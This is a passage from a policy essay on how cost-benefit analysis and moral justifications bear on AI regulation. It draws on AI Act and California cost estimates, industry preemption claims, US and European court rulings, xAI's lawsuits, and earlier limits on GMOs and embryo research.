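Estimates for AI laws also often put figures on the costs but few on the benefits. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, and organisations using such a system might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission described the benefits for safety, fundamental rights and public trust mostly in words. It still proposed the law, because it could treat protecting rights as reason enough.

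California's economists estimated the cost of rules that let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). They assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or about $22,000 to $33,000 in the first year. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would be affected, so they averaged the total costs for a quarter, half and all of them. This gave a first-year cost of $835 million, followed by $125 million to $250 million a year.

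Rinehart objects to the averaging, arguing that a rule that applies to every business should have a cost estimate for every business. He also thinks the hours are too low, and asked three AI chatbots for estimates. Two gave 450 to 730 hours, but this is weak evidence because the chatbots had no records from businesses that had complied. Rinehart's ten-year total of $18 billion to $28 billion is about ten times too high, because the official yearly figures he quotes add up to $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion at the 2 per cent discount rate he uses.

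California's economists priced some benefits of the wider package, mainly the cybercrime losses that security audits would prevent, but not the value to a job applicant of being able to refuse a decision by software. Businesses objected to the package's cost, and applicants who would lose protection if it were narrowed had no comparable figure to cite. In 2025, after those objections, the state's privacy agency narrowed the package and cut its estimated first-year cost by more than half.

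The largest number in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that a federal law overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15 per cent more productive and that a single national rulebook would increase contractors' use of AI by 20 per cent. It multiplies the two to get a 3 per cent saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services.

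The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA takes a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise US output by 1.5 per cent by 2035, and assumes that the government will collect 17.3 per cent of the gain. But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, and CCIA attributes all of it to overriding state laws. CCIA in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for a decade if the state laws stayed. If the laws blocked a tenth of the growth, the lost revenue would be about $56 billion.

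CCIA also assigns no value to preventing the fraud, discrimination or accidents that the state laws might prevent. The estimate is also sensitive to its author's choices. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, estimated savings of up to $269 billion.

Neither figure has persuaded Congress so far. Five weeks after the first appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the sponsors of a House bill on frontier models were rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive. An agency, unlike legislators, would have to answer even a weak estimate if a company submitted it as a comment on a proposed rule.

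### Whether cost-benefit review could stop a frontier AI rule

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced AI models or very large computing clusters report to it every quarter. It estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on these reports. Rinehart notes that the department did not convert the hours into dollars, and that industry groups thought the estimate far too low. At $100 an hour, the cost would be $500,000 a year. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the rule would break even if it prevented one death every twenty years. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would have to prevent one every two years.

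For a catastrophe, the same method gives a probability:

required fall in yearly risk = yearly cost ÷ loss from the catastrophe

An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would be a loss of $10 trillion at the same value per life. A rule costing $500,000 a year would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by 1 in 20 million. A rule costing $1 billion a year, perhaps because it delayed useful products, would need a reduction of 1 in 10,000. People can judge from ordinary experience whether dignity is worth $2.20, but not whether quarterly reports make an attack less likely by 1 in 10,000. Break-even analysis therefore supports cheap precautions against catastrophe well but doesn't settle disputes over expensive ones.

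The reporting rule never faced a serious test of this kind. It was based on a Biden executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

At the time of the proposal, cost-benefit review did not look like a major obstacle to frontier AI rules. Agencies withdrew about 6 per cent of the rules they sent to OIRA, for various reasons, and OIRA sent back fewer than 1 per cent. Many analyses were only a few pages long, and officials often wrote them after deciding what the rule would require. OIRA could use a detailed analysis to argue for a looser limit, but a short discussion in words gave it little basis for doing so. A president who wanted a strict rule could usually get it through review.

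Courts were not very demanding about the economics. Companies challenge most large rules, and judges overturned roughly 30 per cent of those challenged, but usually because the agency had exceeded its powers or broken procedural rules. Judges can reject a cost-benefit analysis as "arbitrary and capricious", which mostly means that the agency failed to explain its choices reasonably. Sunstein has suggested that even a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis could survive without a figure for its benefits, if the agency explained why it could not produce one. An agency worried about an AI catastrophe could make a similar argument.

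The main change since then is Trump's 2025 order, which requires ten repeals for each new rule and caps costs. Break-even analysis doesn't help agencies meet the cap, because a rule that prevents a catastrophe counts as much against it as a useless rule with the same cost. Agencies would find it hard to use the order's national security exemption for a rule that protects people's trust in elections or their right to a human decision.

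In June 2024 the Supreme Court also ended the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency that tried to limit frontier models under an old statute on trade or consumer protection would now have to persuade judges that the statute gives it that power. The rule could fail on that question before anyone examined its benefits.

Judges still leave agencies considerable freedom in their economic analysis. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) notes that courts increasingly read statutes as requiring, or at least allowing, agencies to weigh trade-offs. But in remarks published by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, says courts have not ruled on exactly how agencies should do it. An agency could therefore adopt a frontier AI rule with benefits described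 only in words. A later administration could use the same freedom to price the savings from repealing the rule without quantifying the added danger.

Congress could make both outcomes depend less on who is president by writing the limit into a statute. If it leaves the details to an agency, it can state that preventing a particular harm justifies regulation and specify how the agency should decide how far to regulate. In the conflict minerals statute, Congress included the justification but not the method, and the commission had to choose how strict to be without an estimate of the rule's benefits.

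## Court rulings on laws that rest on moral grounds

The Supreme Court has enforced Congress's decision to put a value above cost, even when the result looked absurd. By 1978 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had almost finished the Tellico Dam. Completing it would have destroyed the only known home of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to ensure that their projects did not threaten a listed species. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, six of the nine justices stopped the dam, although Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. They held that Congress had treated the value of endangered species as "incalculable", so judges could not weigh it against the cost of abandoning the dam.

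The ruling blocked the dam for about fifteen months. Congress first created a committee of senior officials who could exempt projects from the Act. The committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, largely because the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. Congress then ordered the dam completed in a spending bill. An economic test would have spared the fish, but legislators who wanted the dam overrode both that test and their own moral rule. Legislators could likewise override an absolute limit on AI.

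### How a statute's wording brings cost in or keeps it out

The feasibility standard in the 1981 cotton-dust case, *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, was less absolute. Congress had told the Labor Department to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". The justices ruled five to three that the department did not also have to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The majority read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and thought Congress had already weighed the costs against the benefits.

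Officials may count technology that companies could still develop. They judge whether the industry as a whole can afford a rule, so some firms may close. But in a benzene case a year before the cotton-dust ruling, the Court had required the department to show first that workers faced a significant risk. Under the leading opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes might be. Officials did not need precise figures, and they could lean towards overprotection where the science was uncertain.

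Congress could give an AI regulator the same standard, so that it would not have to put a price on a catastrophe. The regulator would still need evidence that the risk was significant, and nobody has measured the probability of humans losing control of AI. Congress could avoid that difficulty by declaring in the statute that the risk is significant.

The Clean Air Act excludes cost more firmly. It requires the EPA to set national air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), all nine justices held that the agency may not consider cost when it sets them. States may consider cost later, when they decide which polluters must cut back. The Court also rejected the industry's argument that such a vague instruction gave Congress's own power to the agency, reading "requisite" to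 mean sufficient but no stricter than necessary. Congress can therefore give an agency a goal without putting a monetary value on it, and let the agency set the numerical limits.

The word "appropriate" led to a different result in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Congress had told the EPA to regulate toxic pollution from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided to regulate without considering cost, which it planned to consider when it set the limits. It later estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could price only $4 million to $6 million in yearly benefits from cutting the toxic pollutants themselves, but expected a further $37 billion to $90 billion from cleaner air in general. Five justices held that an agency cannot find a rule appropriate if it has ignored cost. The four dissenters agreed that agencies must consider cost unless Congress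 provides otherwise, but thought the EPA had done so in time.

The majority added that it was not requiring a formal analysis that gives every advantage and disadvantage a money value. An agency limiting AI under similar wording would have to discuss the cost, but could weigh it against a harm described only in words. Where a statute doesn't say whether to compare costs and benefits, an agency may choose to do so. The Court allowed this in *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), which concerned the EPA's rules on power plants that suck in fish.

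When a legislature, rather than an agency, sets a limit, federal courts usually ask only whether the law has a rational connection to a legitimate aim. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A cap on the computation used to train AI could pass that test without any economic analysis. Courts demand more when a law restricts a protected liberty or free speech, or when a state burdens trade with other states.

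### The votes in the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Judges have inferred from this power a doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike still fails if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" in relation to its "putative local benefits". This is about as close as American constitutional law comes to a cost-benefit test for legislatures, though the test is lenient.

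In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered how the doctrine applies to a moral law. California's voters had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs confined so tightly that they could not lie down, stand up or turn around freely. The ban, passed in 2018, applied equally to farmers inside and outside California, but the state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Their trade associations argued that the Constitution almost automatically forbids a state law that controls business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that theory. The associations also relied on *Pike*, and the justices disagreed about two questions raised by that argument, according to the Court's summary in Justia's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

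| Justices | Could courts weigh the moral benefits against the economic costs? | Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden on trade? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the lower court |

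The ban survived by five votes to four, but neither reason for dismissing the *Pike* claim had a majority. Only three justices held that the benefits and costs were incommensurable and that the people and their elected representatives should choose between them. The other six thought courts could weigh them. Legislators who cite *Ross* as proof that judges will never weigh a moral law against its costs are therefore relying on a view that only three justices held. A challenger who documents a heavy burden on trade may still persuade a court to weigh that burden against the law's benefits.

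Gorsuch borrowed Antonin Scalia's comparison of this kind of balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Dorf (2023), in *Against Incommensurability in the Prop 12 Case and Beyond*, replies that even a line and a rock are sometimes easy to compare, since a line from the Earth to the sun is longer than a pebble is heavy. Dorf concludes that Gorsuch's real objection is to giving judges so much discretion, and that the alternatives to balancing require just as much.

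That is a good answer to the claim that weighing is impossible, which philosophers also dispute, but it does less to show that judges should overrule voters. Jordan (2023), in *Commerce in the Balance*, also thinks the talk of incommensurability goes too far, since it would imply that much state legislation is arbitrary. But he would still abandon *Pike* balancing, because it prevents states from choosing among moral outlooks the Constitution permits. Suppose a judge found that California's ban would spare very few pigs. Under *Pike*, the benefit would be small. But voters who wanted only to stop taking part in cruelty would not measure the ban's benefit by the number of pigs it spared.

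Jordan's argument would also protect a state that barred software from sentencing defendants because the state believed defendants were owed a human judge. The argument's weakness is that farmers in Iowa and Indiana had no vote in California. People outside a state can bear most of the cost of laws based on its moral beliefs, and until Congress acts, a court may be the only place where they can object.

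### State AI laws and trade between states

Investors in AI have emphasized that objection. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) set out the position of a16z, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups. They accept that states may punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination, but object to state laws on how developers build and test models, including New York's RAISE Act on frontier models and Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination.

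Perault and Ramaswamy mainly argue that AI developers have fewer ways to limit the burden of a state law than pork producers had. A farmer could raise some pigs to California's standard, stop selling there or charge more. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't keep it out of New York. It can't write a safety plan that covers only one state's risks, and if the model is free, it has no price to raise. They also doubt the benefits of such laws, because a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release a dangerous model. They warn that a judge who accepted a state's safety claims without evidence might overestimate what its law achieves.

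They misreport *Ross* in two ways that affect the argument. They make the ruling look better for states than it was by saying that a majority found the burden on trade insufficient, when only four justices did. But they also make it look worse by saying that the four dissenters would have struck down the ban, when those justices would have sent the case back for further argument.

States can also reply that the Constitution does not guarantee anyone a preferred business model. Four justices in *Ross* thought that harm to some producers' favoured "methods of operation" did not count as a substantial burden, and releasing models openly or free of charge may be such a method. Perault and Ramaswamy anticipate this argument and answer that, on that view, one state could end free access for the whole country. That would be a serious harm, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model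 is unlikely to end free access because it has to publish a safety plan.

The dispute over evidence matters more. If judges insist on proof that a safety plan prevents catastrophes, the law will fail however large the danger, because no state can supply that proof for a catastrophe that has never happened. If they accept any benefit a state claims, the test constrains states little. The word "putative" in *Pike* favours the states, but it leaves open how plausible a benefit must be. A judge who took the weighing seriously would face the same problem as an agency doing break-even analysis of an expensive precaution.

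A state law is more likely to survive a court challenge if it regulates what companies offer to the state's own residents. In 2025 the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales that took place entirely elsewhere. A ban on offering a dangerous model to Minnesotans would more closely resemble California's pork law, while a Minnesota rule on how a Texas company trains its models would more closely resemble the drug law, even if Minnesotans later used those models.

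President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set the federal government against many of these laws. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy (National Law Review, 2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force must win in court unless Congress passes one of the bills that would override state laws.

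In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a case against a state AI law for the first time, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block Colorado's law, which required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring and health care. xAI argued that the law failed the *Pike* test because it would force the company to retrain its Grok model nationwide for speculative local benefits. It also claimed that the law was too vague and violated free speech and equal protection.

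The department made only the equal protection claim. It argued that a company can remove unintended statistical gaps between groups only by treating people differently because of their race or sex, and that the law wrongly exempted efforts to increase diversity. Colorado thought fairness required attention to unequal results, while the department thought it required ignoring race and sex. Both relied on non-monetised grounds, so an estimate of compliance costs would not have helped a judge choose between them.

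No judge has decided between the two sides. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the Colorado law on 27 April, but Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the department and Colorado had jointly asked for the pause because legislators might change the law. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, which drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). From January 2027, people who receive an adverse decision can ask for an explanation and for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

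The lawsuit continues. Colorado adopted detailed rules in November, and xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block the new law. The state cannot enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The case shows that a lawsuit can pressure legislators before any judge rules, though Colorado's governor had already wanted to amend the first law.

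### When disapproval is the only reason

Lawyers who doubt that morality alone can support a law usually cite *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against sex between people of the same sex. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for five justices that a state may not prohibit a practice just because a majority has traditionally viewed it as immoral. A sixth, Sandra Day O'Connor, voted to strike down the law because it punished only same-sex couples. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that the ruling meant the end of all laws based on morals.

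*Lawrence* has not had that effect. Kennedy stressed that the case involved consenting adults in private, and did not involve minors, coercion, public conduct or prostitution. Lower courts have disagreed about what else *Lawrence* protects. In 2007 a federal appeals court upheld Alabama's ban on selling sex toys, holding that public morality was still a legitimate reason for a law. A year later another appeals court struck down a similar ban in Texas, holding that the state could not use its view of morality to restrict private conduct.

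These are probably the closest precedents for a law that limited adults to an hour a day with an AI companion. If legislators defended the limit only by saying that love for a machine is degrading, the result might depend on which court heard the case. Evidence of manipulative design would give them a stronger defense. *Lawrence* gives courts little reason to strike down a ban on AI systems that could take over government, since building one is not private conduct and a takeover would harm everyone.

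### Free speech

The First Amendment is a greater obstacle for laws about what AI systems produce. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court wanted proof that the games caused harm, but the state's studies showed only a correlation between the games and aggression. A legislature therefore needs strong evidence to restrict a game because of its content, though it may rely on speculation when it regulates cable television.

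A ban on selling torture games would almost certainly fail under that ruling, and neither moral objections nor a favourable cost-benefit analysis would save it. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the government proposed that courts weigh the value of speech against its social costs to decide whether it deserves protection. The Court called that idea "startling and dangerous".

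The legal position is different when an image shows a real person. In 2002 the Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images of imaginary children, partly because making them did not involve abusing a real child. It left in place a separate ban on altering pictures of real children, which the challengers had not contested.

Minnesota's law against "nudification" forbids companies to let users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate part that the original did not show. Legislators heard from three women but did not put a price on the harm. One woman said that a friend she had trusted for over 20 years had used a family photograph to make pornographic images of her, and had done the same to more than 80 others. The legislature passed the bill, which carries penalties of up to $500,000, by 197 votes to 1.

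In July 2026, days before the law took effect, xAI sued. It accepts that the state may try to stop people spreading fake nude images without consent, but argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much. TechSpot reports that the company gave pictures of shirtless men and harmless images of swimwear as examples of what the law would wrongly cover. If xAI is right that the law targets content, the state will probably have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

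The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, argues that the state's nudification law regulates what a tool can do, and that providing a tool is conduct, not speech. It cites a 2026 appeals ruling that computer code for 3D-printed guns was not expressive. That argument would also support a state ban on models that can design weapons. It is less convincing for nudification, because nobody can tell whether the tool has broken the law without looking at what the picture shows. The state's better argument may be that the law survives even the strictest constitutional test. In 2020, Minnesota's supreme court held that a law against sharing real intimate images without consent passed that test.

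No court has yet decided the question. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He also thought the public interest strongly favoured a law the state had enacted "democratically and nearly unanimously" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not rule on the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026).

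On 2 October the appeals court suspended the law while xAI's appeal continues. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* describes the order as one sentence long and without reasons, so it is unclear which of xAI's arguments persuaded the judges. The order is still a bad sign for Minnesota, because judges normally consider a challenger's chance of winning before they suspend a law. It also shows that a nearly unanimous vote and a harm the company acknowledges may not be enough to keep a law in force.

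Laws that require companies to disclose information have done better so far. California requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block that law because xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*). The appeals judges also seemed sceptical of the company's case at a hearing in November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The same appeals court has ruled against some disclosure duties for social media companies, so a law requiring developers to publish opinions about controversial risks could fare differently.

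### Human dignity and public morals abroad

European judges have allowed a city to ban a game that American judges would probably have protected. In 1994 the city of Bonn forbade the company Omega to run a game in which players fired laser guns at one another. German courts agreed that "playing at killing" people violated human dignity, which the German constitution protects. Omega used equipment and a game format from a British firm, and complained that the ban interfered with its right to buy services from another EU member state, where the game was legal.

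In 2004, the European Court of Justice upheld Bonn's ban on a laser game in which players shot at people. It held that protecting dignity was a legitimate reason to restrict trade, even if other member states understood dignity differently. Bonn did not have to show that the game made anyone violent or that the public would pay to be rid of it. The ban did have to be proportionate, and the court thought it was, because the city had not prohibited other laser games.

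A European country could cite *Omega* in defence of a ban on torture games. The precedent is not exact, since Omega's customers shot at real people and a simulated victim has no dignity to violate. The ruling better supports a ban on software that sentences defendants, because defendants are real people whose dignity is at stake.

World trade law also allows governments to restrict trade on moral grounds. In 2009 the European Union banned most products made from seals because its citizens objected to the cruelty of commercial hunts. Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, accepted that the ban was "necessary to protect public morals". Canada had argued that Europe tolerated similar suffering in its slaughterhouses and deer hunts, but the Appellate Body said a government need not respond to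 every similar moral concern in the same way.

To decide whether a measure is "necessary", WTO judges still weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work as well. They do not convert any of this into money. The European Union lost part of the case because of an exception for seals hunted by Inuit communities. Officials had applied it in a way that helped hunters in Greenland far more than those in Canada, and they had not justified the difference. The Union changed the exception in 2015 and kept the ban.

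Companies mostly sell AI as an online service, and the WTO's agreement on services has its own exception for public morals. The United States relied on it in 2005 to defend its ban on foreign gambling websites. The Appellate Body accepted the moral aim, but the United States could not show that it applied the ban equally, because a federal statute appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races online. A government that banned foreign AI companions as degrading, while letting its own companies sell them, would have the same problem.

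## Moral and social limits on earlier technologies

In 2017 Norway banned a genetically modified maize that its own experts considered safe, citing the WTO's seal ruling. Several governments, including Norway's, had limited biotechnology on moral or social grounds without putting a monetary value on those concerns. Some of these limits date from the early 1990s, long enough ago to see how officials applied them and what they cost.

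### Norway's test of social benefit

In 1993, when gene technology was still young, Norway's parliament wanted to judge it by more than its safety. The *Gene Technology Act* (1993), in the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's English translation, aims to ensure that people make and use genetically modified organisms in an "ethically justifiable and socially acceptable manner". Officials may approve a release only if it poses no risk to health or the environment. They must also give "considerable weight" to whether it will benefit society and promote sustainable development.

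Applicants answer a list of questions. In a presentation, Linnestad, an official at the environment ministry, suggests asking whether anyone needs the product, whether better alternatives exist, and whether the product would cause problems for existing producers. Applicants don't have to give their answers in monetary terms. An advisory council then gives its opinion on ethics, social benefit and sustainability, and the authorities can refuse an application on any one of these grounds.

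Norway is not in the EU, but a treaty on access to the EU's market binds it to the EU's directive on releasing genetically modified organisms. A product approved under that directive is legal in Norway by default, but the government may prohibit it if it conflicts with the purpose of the Act.

The Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Amendment to the regulations* (2017) describes how Norway decided to ban maize line 1507 even though the ministry accepted that it was safe. The maize makes its own insecticide and survives the weedkiller glufosinate ammonium, and the EU had approved it for animal feed and industrial use. In 2013, 15 of the 19 members of an advisory council recommended a ban. The Environment Agency disagreed in 2016, concluding that the maize was as safe as any other and that nothing about its ethics or usefulness justified prohibiting it.

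Norway had withdrawn glufosinate from its own market in 2008 because it harmed health and the environment. The ministry argued that many Norwegians thought it wrong to import maize that farmers abroad had grown with it, and that this objection alone justified a ban. To show public opinion, it cited consultation responses and surveys, including a March 2017 survey that found attitudes to biotechnology in food had changed little in 22 years. Labels would not have satisfied the main objectors, who wanted Norway to have no part in the trade.

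A country has a serious moral reason not to profit from a danger it will not accept at home, but Norway applied this reasoning unevenly. The ban covers only living maize that could sprout. Meal and oil from the same maize, grown with the same weedkiller, fall under the food law, which has no ethics test. The ban also required little sacrifice, since the ministry knew of no Norwegian farmer or feed producer who wanted the maize. In the same round of decisions, the ministry allowed five carnations with altered petal colours and banned three kinds of oilseed rape, mainly because spilled seed could spread in the wild.

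The maize ban is the only one Norway has based solely on the ethical and social criteria, according to *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026), a statement by the advisory council Bioteknologirådet. Even so, carnations are the only modified organisms Norway has approved for sale under the Act. Few companies have applied. The council thinks the extra requirements may have deterred them, but so may Norway's separate approval procedures and doubts about whether anyone would buy their products.

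In May 2025 parliament narrowed the test. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 63* (2025) lets officials approve field trials without considering ethics, social benefit or sustainability, and bars them from considering these factors when they assess clinical trials of medicines. In March 2026 the Environment Agency approved a field trial of a blight-resistant potato, the first approved since the Act took effect 33 years earlier.

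In June 2026, ten of the council's fifteen members called for abolishing the test, partly because it serves almost entirely to restrict products. Norway can forbid a product that the EU allows, but it cannot allow one that the EU has forbidden, however much the product would benefit society. The other five members valued the test as democratic control over gene technology. In 2023, a government-appointed committee had also supported keeping the criteria, though it wanted officials to combine them in a single ethical judgement. All fifteen members agreed that if the test stays, the government must make it clearer. Applicants often cannot supply the required information, so the council has to guess at a product's benefits.

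### Opting out of modified crops in the EU

The EU approves genetically modified crops centrally, after scientists assess the risks. Before 2015, some national governments banned approved crops by citing new evidence of danger, although their concerns went beyond safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave them two ways to refuse crops more directly.

While a crop is awaiting approval or renewal, a government can ask for its territory to be excluded without giving a reason. If the company does not object within 30 days, the approval excludes that territory. If the company does object, the government can still ban the crop, but the ban must be proportionate and based on compelling grounds. The directive's examples include land use, farm policy and socioeconomic impacts, and its preamble mentions cultural traditions. A government can also cite "public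 policy", but only in combination with another ground. A ban may not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. The government must give the European Commission 75 days to comment on a draft, but need not follow its advice.

Governments had six months in 2015 to opt out of crops already approved or awaiting a decision. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016) lists nineteen that asked to exclude MON 810, an insect-resistant maize made by Monsanto. Seventeen, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, excluded it from their whole territory. Belgium excluded it only from Wallonia, and the United Kingdom excluded it from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but not England. Monsanto did not object to any request, so none of the nineteen had to defend a social or cultural reason. Roger, who compared the Norwegian and EU rules in *In the Public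 Interest*, had expected disputes over how far such reasons could go.

An Italian farmer, Giorgio Fidenato, planted MON 810 despite the ban. The authorities fined him and ordered him to destroy the crop, and he challenged the ban. In February 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, upheld the procedure (*Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified organisms*, 2026). The judges said that legislators have broad discretion over questions with political, economic and social effects. In the full ruling, *Joined Cases C-364/24 and C-393/24* (2026), they added that a ban adopted without stated reasons need not fit any of the listed grounds. They also held that there was no interference with the freedom to run a business, because Monsanto had not objected. That is a weak answer to Fidenato, who had not agreed to the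 ban and whose business lost the crop.

The opt-outs apply only to growing modified crops. Farmers in all nineteen countries can still buy imported modified feed, and Bioteknologirådet counted 89 modified products approved for food and feed in the EU in February 2026. Restricting only cultivation makes little sense if genetic modification is wrong in itself, but more if a country mainly wants to protect its landscape and local ways of farming. A government that changes its mind can ask to be included in the approval again without the company's consent.

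A law adopted in June 2026 will narrow the opt-out. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production*, plants with a few genetic changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will count as conventional once officials verify them. Governments can still refuse plants with more complex changes. Plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers cannot count as conventional, because the European Parliament insisted on excluding them.

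### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory, was born in England in 1978. IVF also gave scientists human embryos to study. The government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. Some people thought an embryo was a person from fertilisation, which would rule out all research that destroyed it. Others thought an early embryo was a cluster of cells with no moral claims. In 1984 the committee recommended that the law give the embryo some protection, but less than it gives a person.

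An embryo develops gradually, so this position did not determine when research should stop. The committee thought the public would not trust researchers who set their own limit, and recommended 14 days. At about that time a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so some philosophers deny that it is yet one individual. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested a limit of 17 days, when the nervous system starts to develop.

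Warnock later said that the committee had not chosen the number arbitrarily, and that it also had a practical advantage because "everyone can count up to 14" (BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026)). Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. Researchers must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first (Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, licenses each project but cannot permit anyone to exceed the limit.

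For about 25 years the 14-day limit placed almost no restriction on researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for nearly two weeks and then stopped. The American team was following a scientific guideline, since no federal law set a limit. Scientists can now grow embryos past day 14, according to PoliticsHome, and many want permission to do so.

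Supporters of a 28-day limit on embryo research hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders, whose causes may lie in the third and fourth weeks. Bristows' *Human embryo research should we re-draw the line* calls this period a "black box" and reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit. The British regulator recommended the same limit in 2024. Supporters chose 28 days partly because scientists can study later stages in tissue donated after abortions.

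The British public may also be willing to change the 14-day limit on embryo research. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* describes a consultation in which 70 people spent 15 hours on the issue, including meetings with scientists and ethicists, and most supported some extension or change. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) announced a larger exercise in February 2026, with more than 100 people, as part of a review meant to inform new legislation.

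The Council's director, Danielle Hamm, said when the review began that the basic ethical considerations may have changed little since 1990, but that scientific advances and changing social norms could affect how people respond to them (Nuffield Council on Bioethics). A day-14 embryo is the same as it was then, but society now gives up more knowledge by protecting it. The limit is therefore starting to look like one of Kelman's thresholds, which no longer hold when the sacrifice becomes extreme. Supporters of a change can fairly point out that 14 days was always a compromise. But if Parliament moves the limit because researchers have reached it, it will need a better reason to refuse another extension when they reach day 28.

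The law's wording is also becoming dated. It counts days from fertilisation, but scientists can now build embryo-like structures from stem cells without fertilising an egg.

### American limits on stem-cell funding

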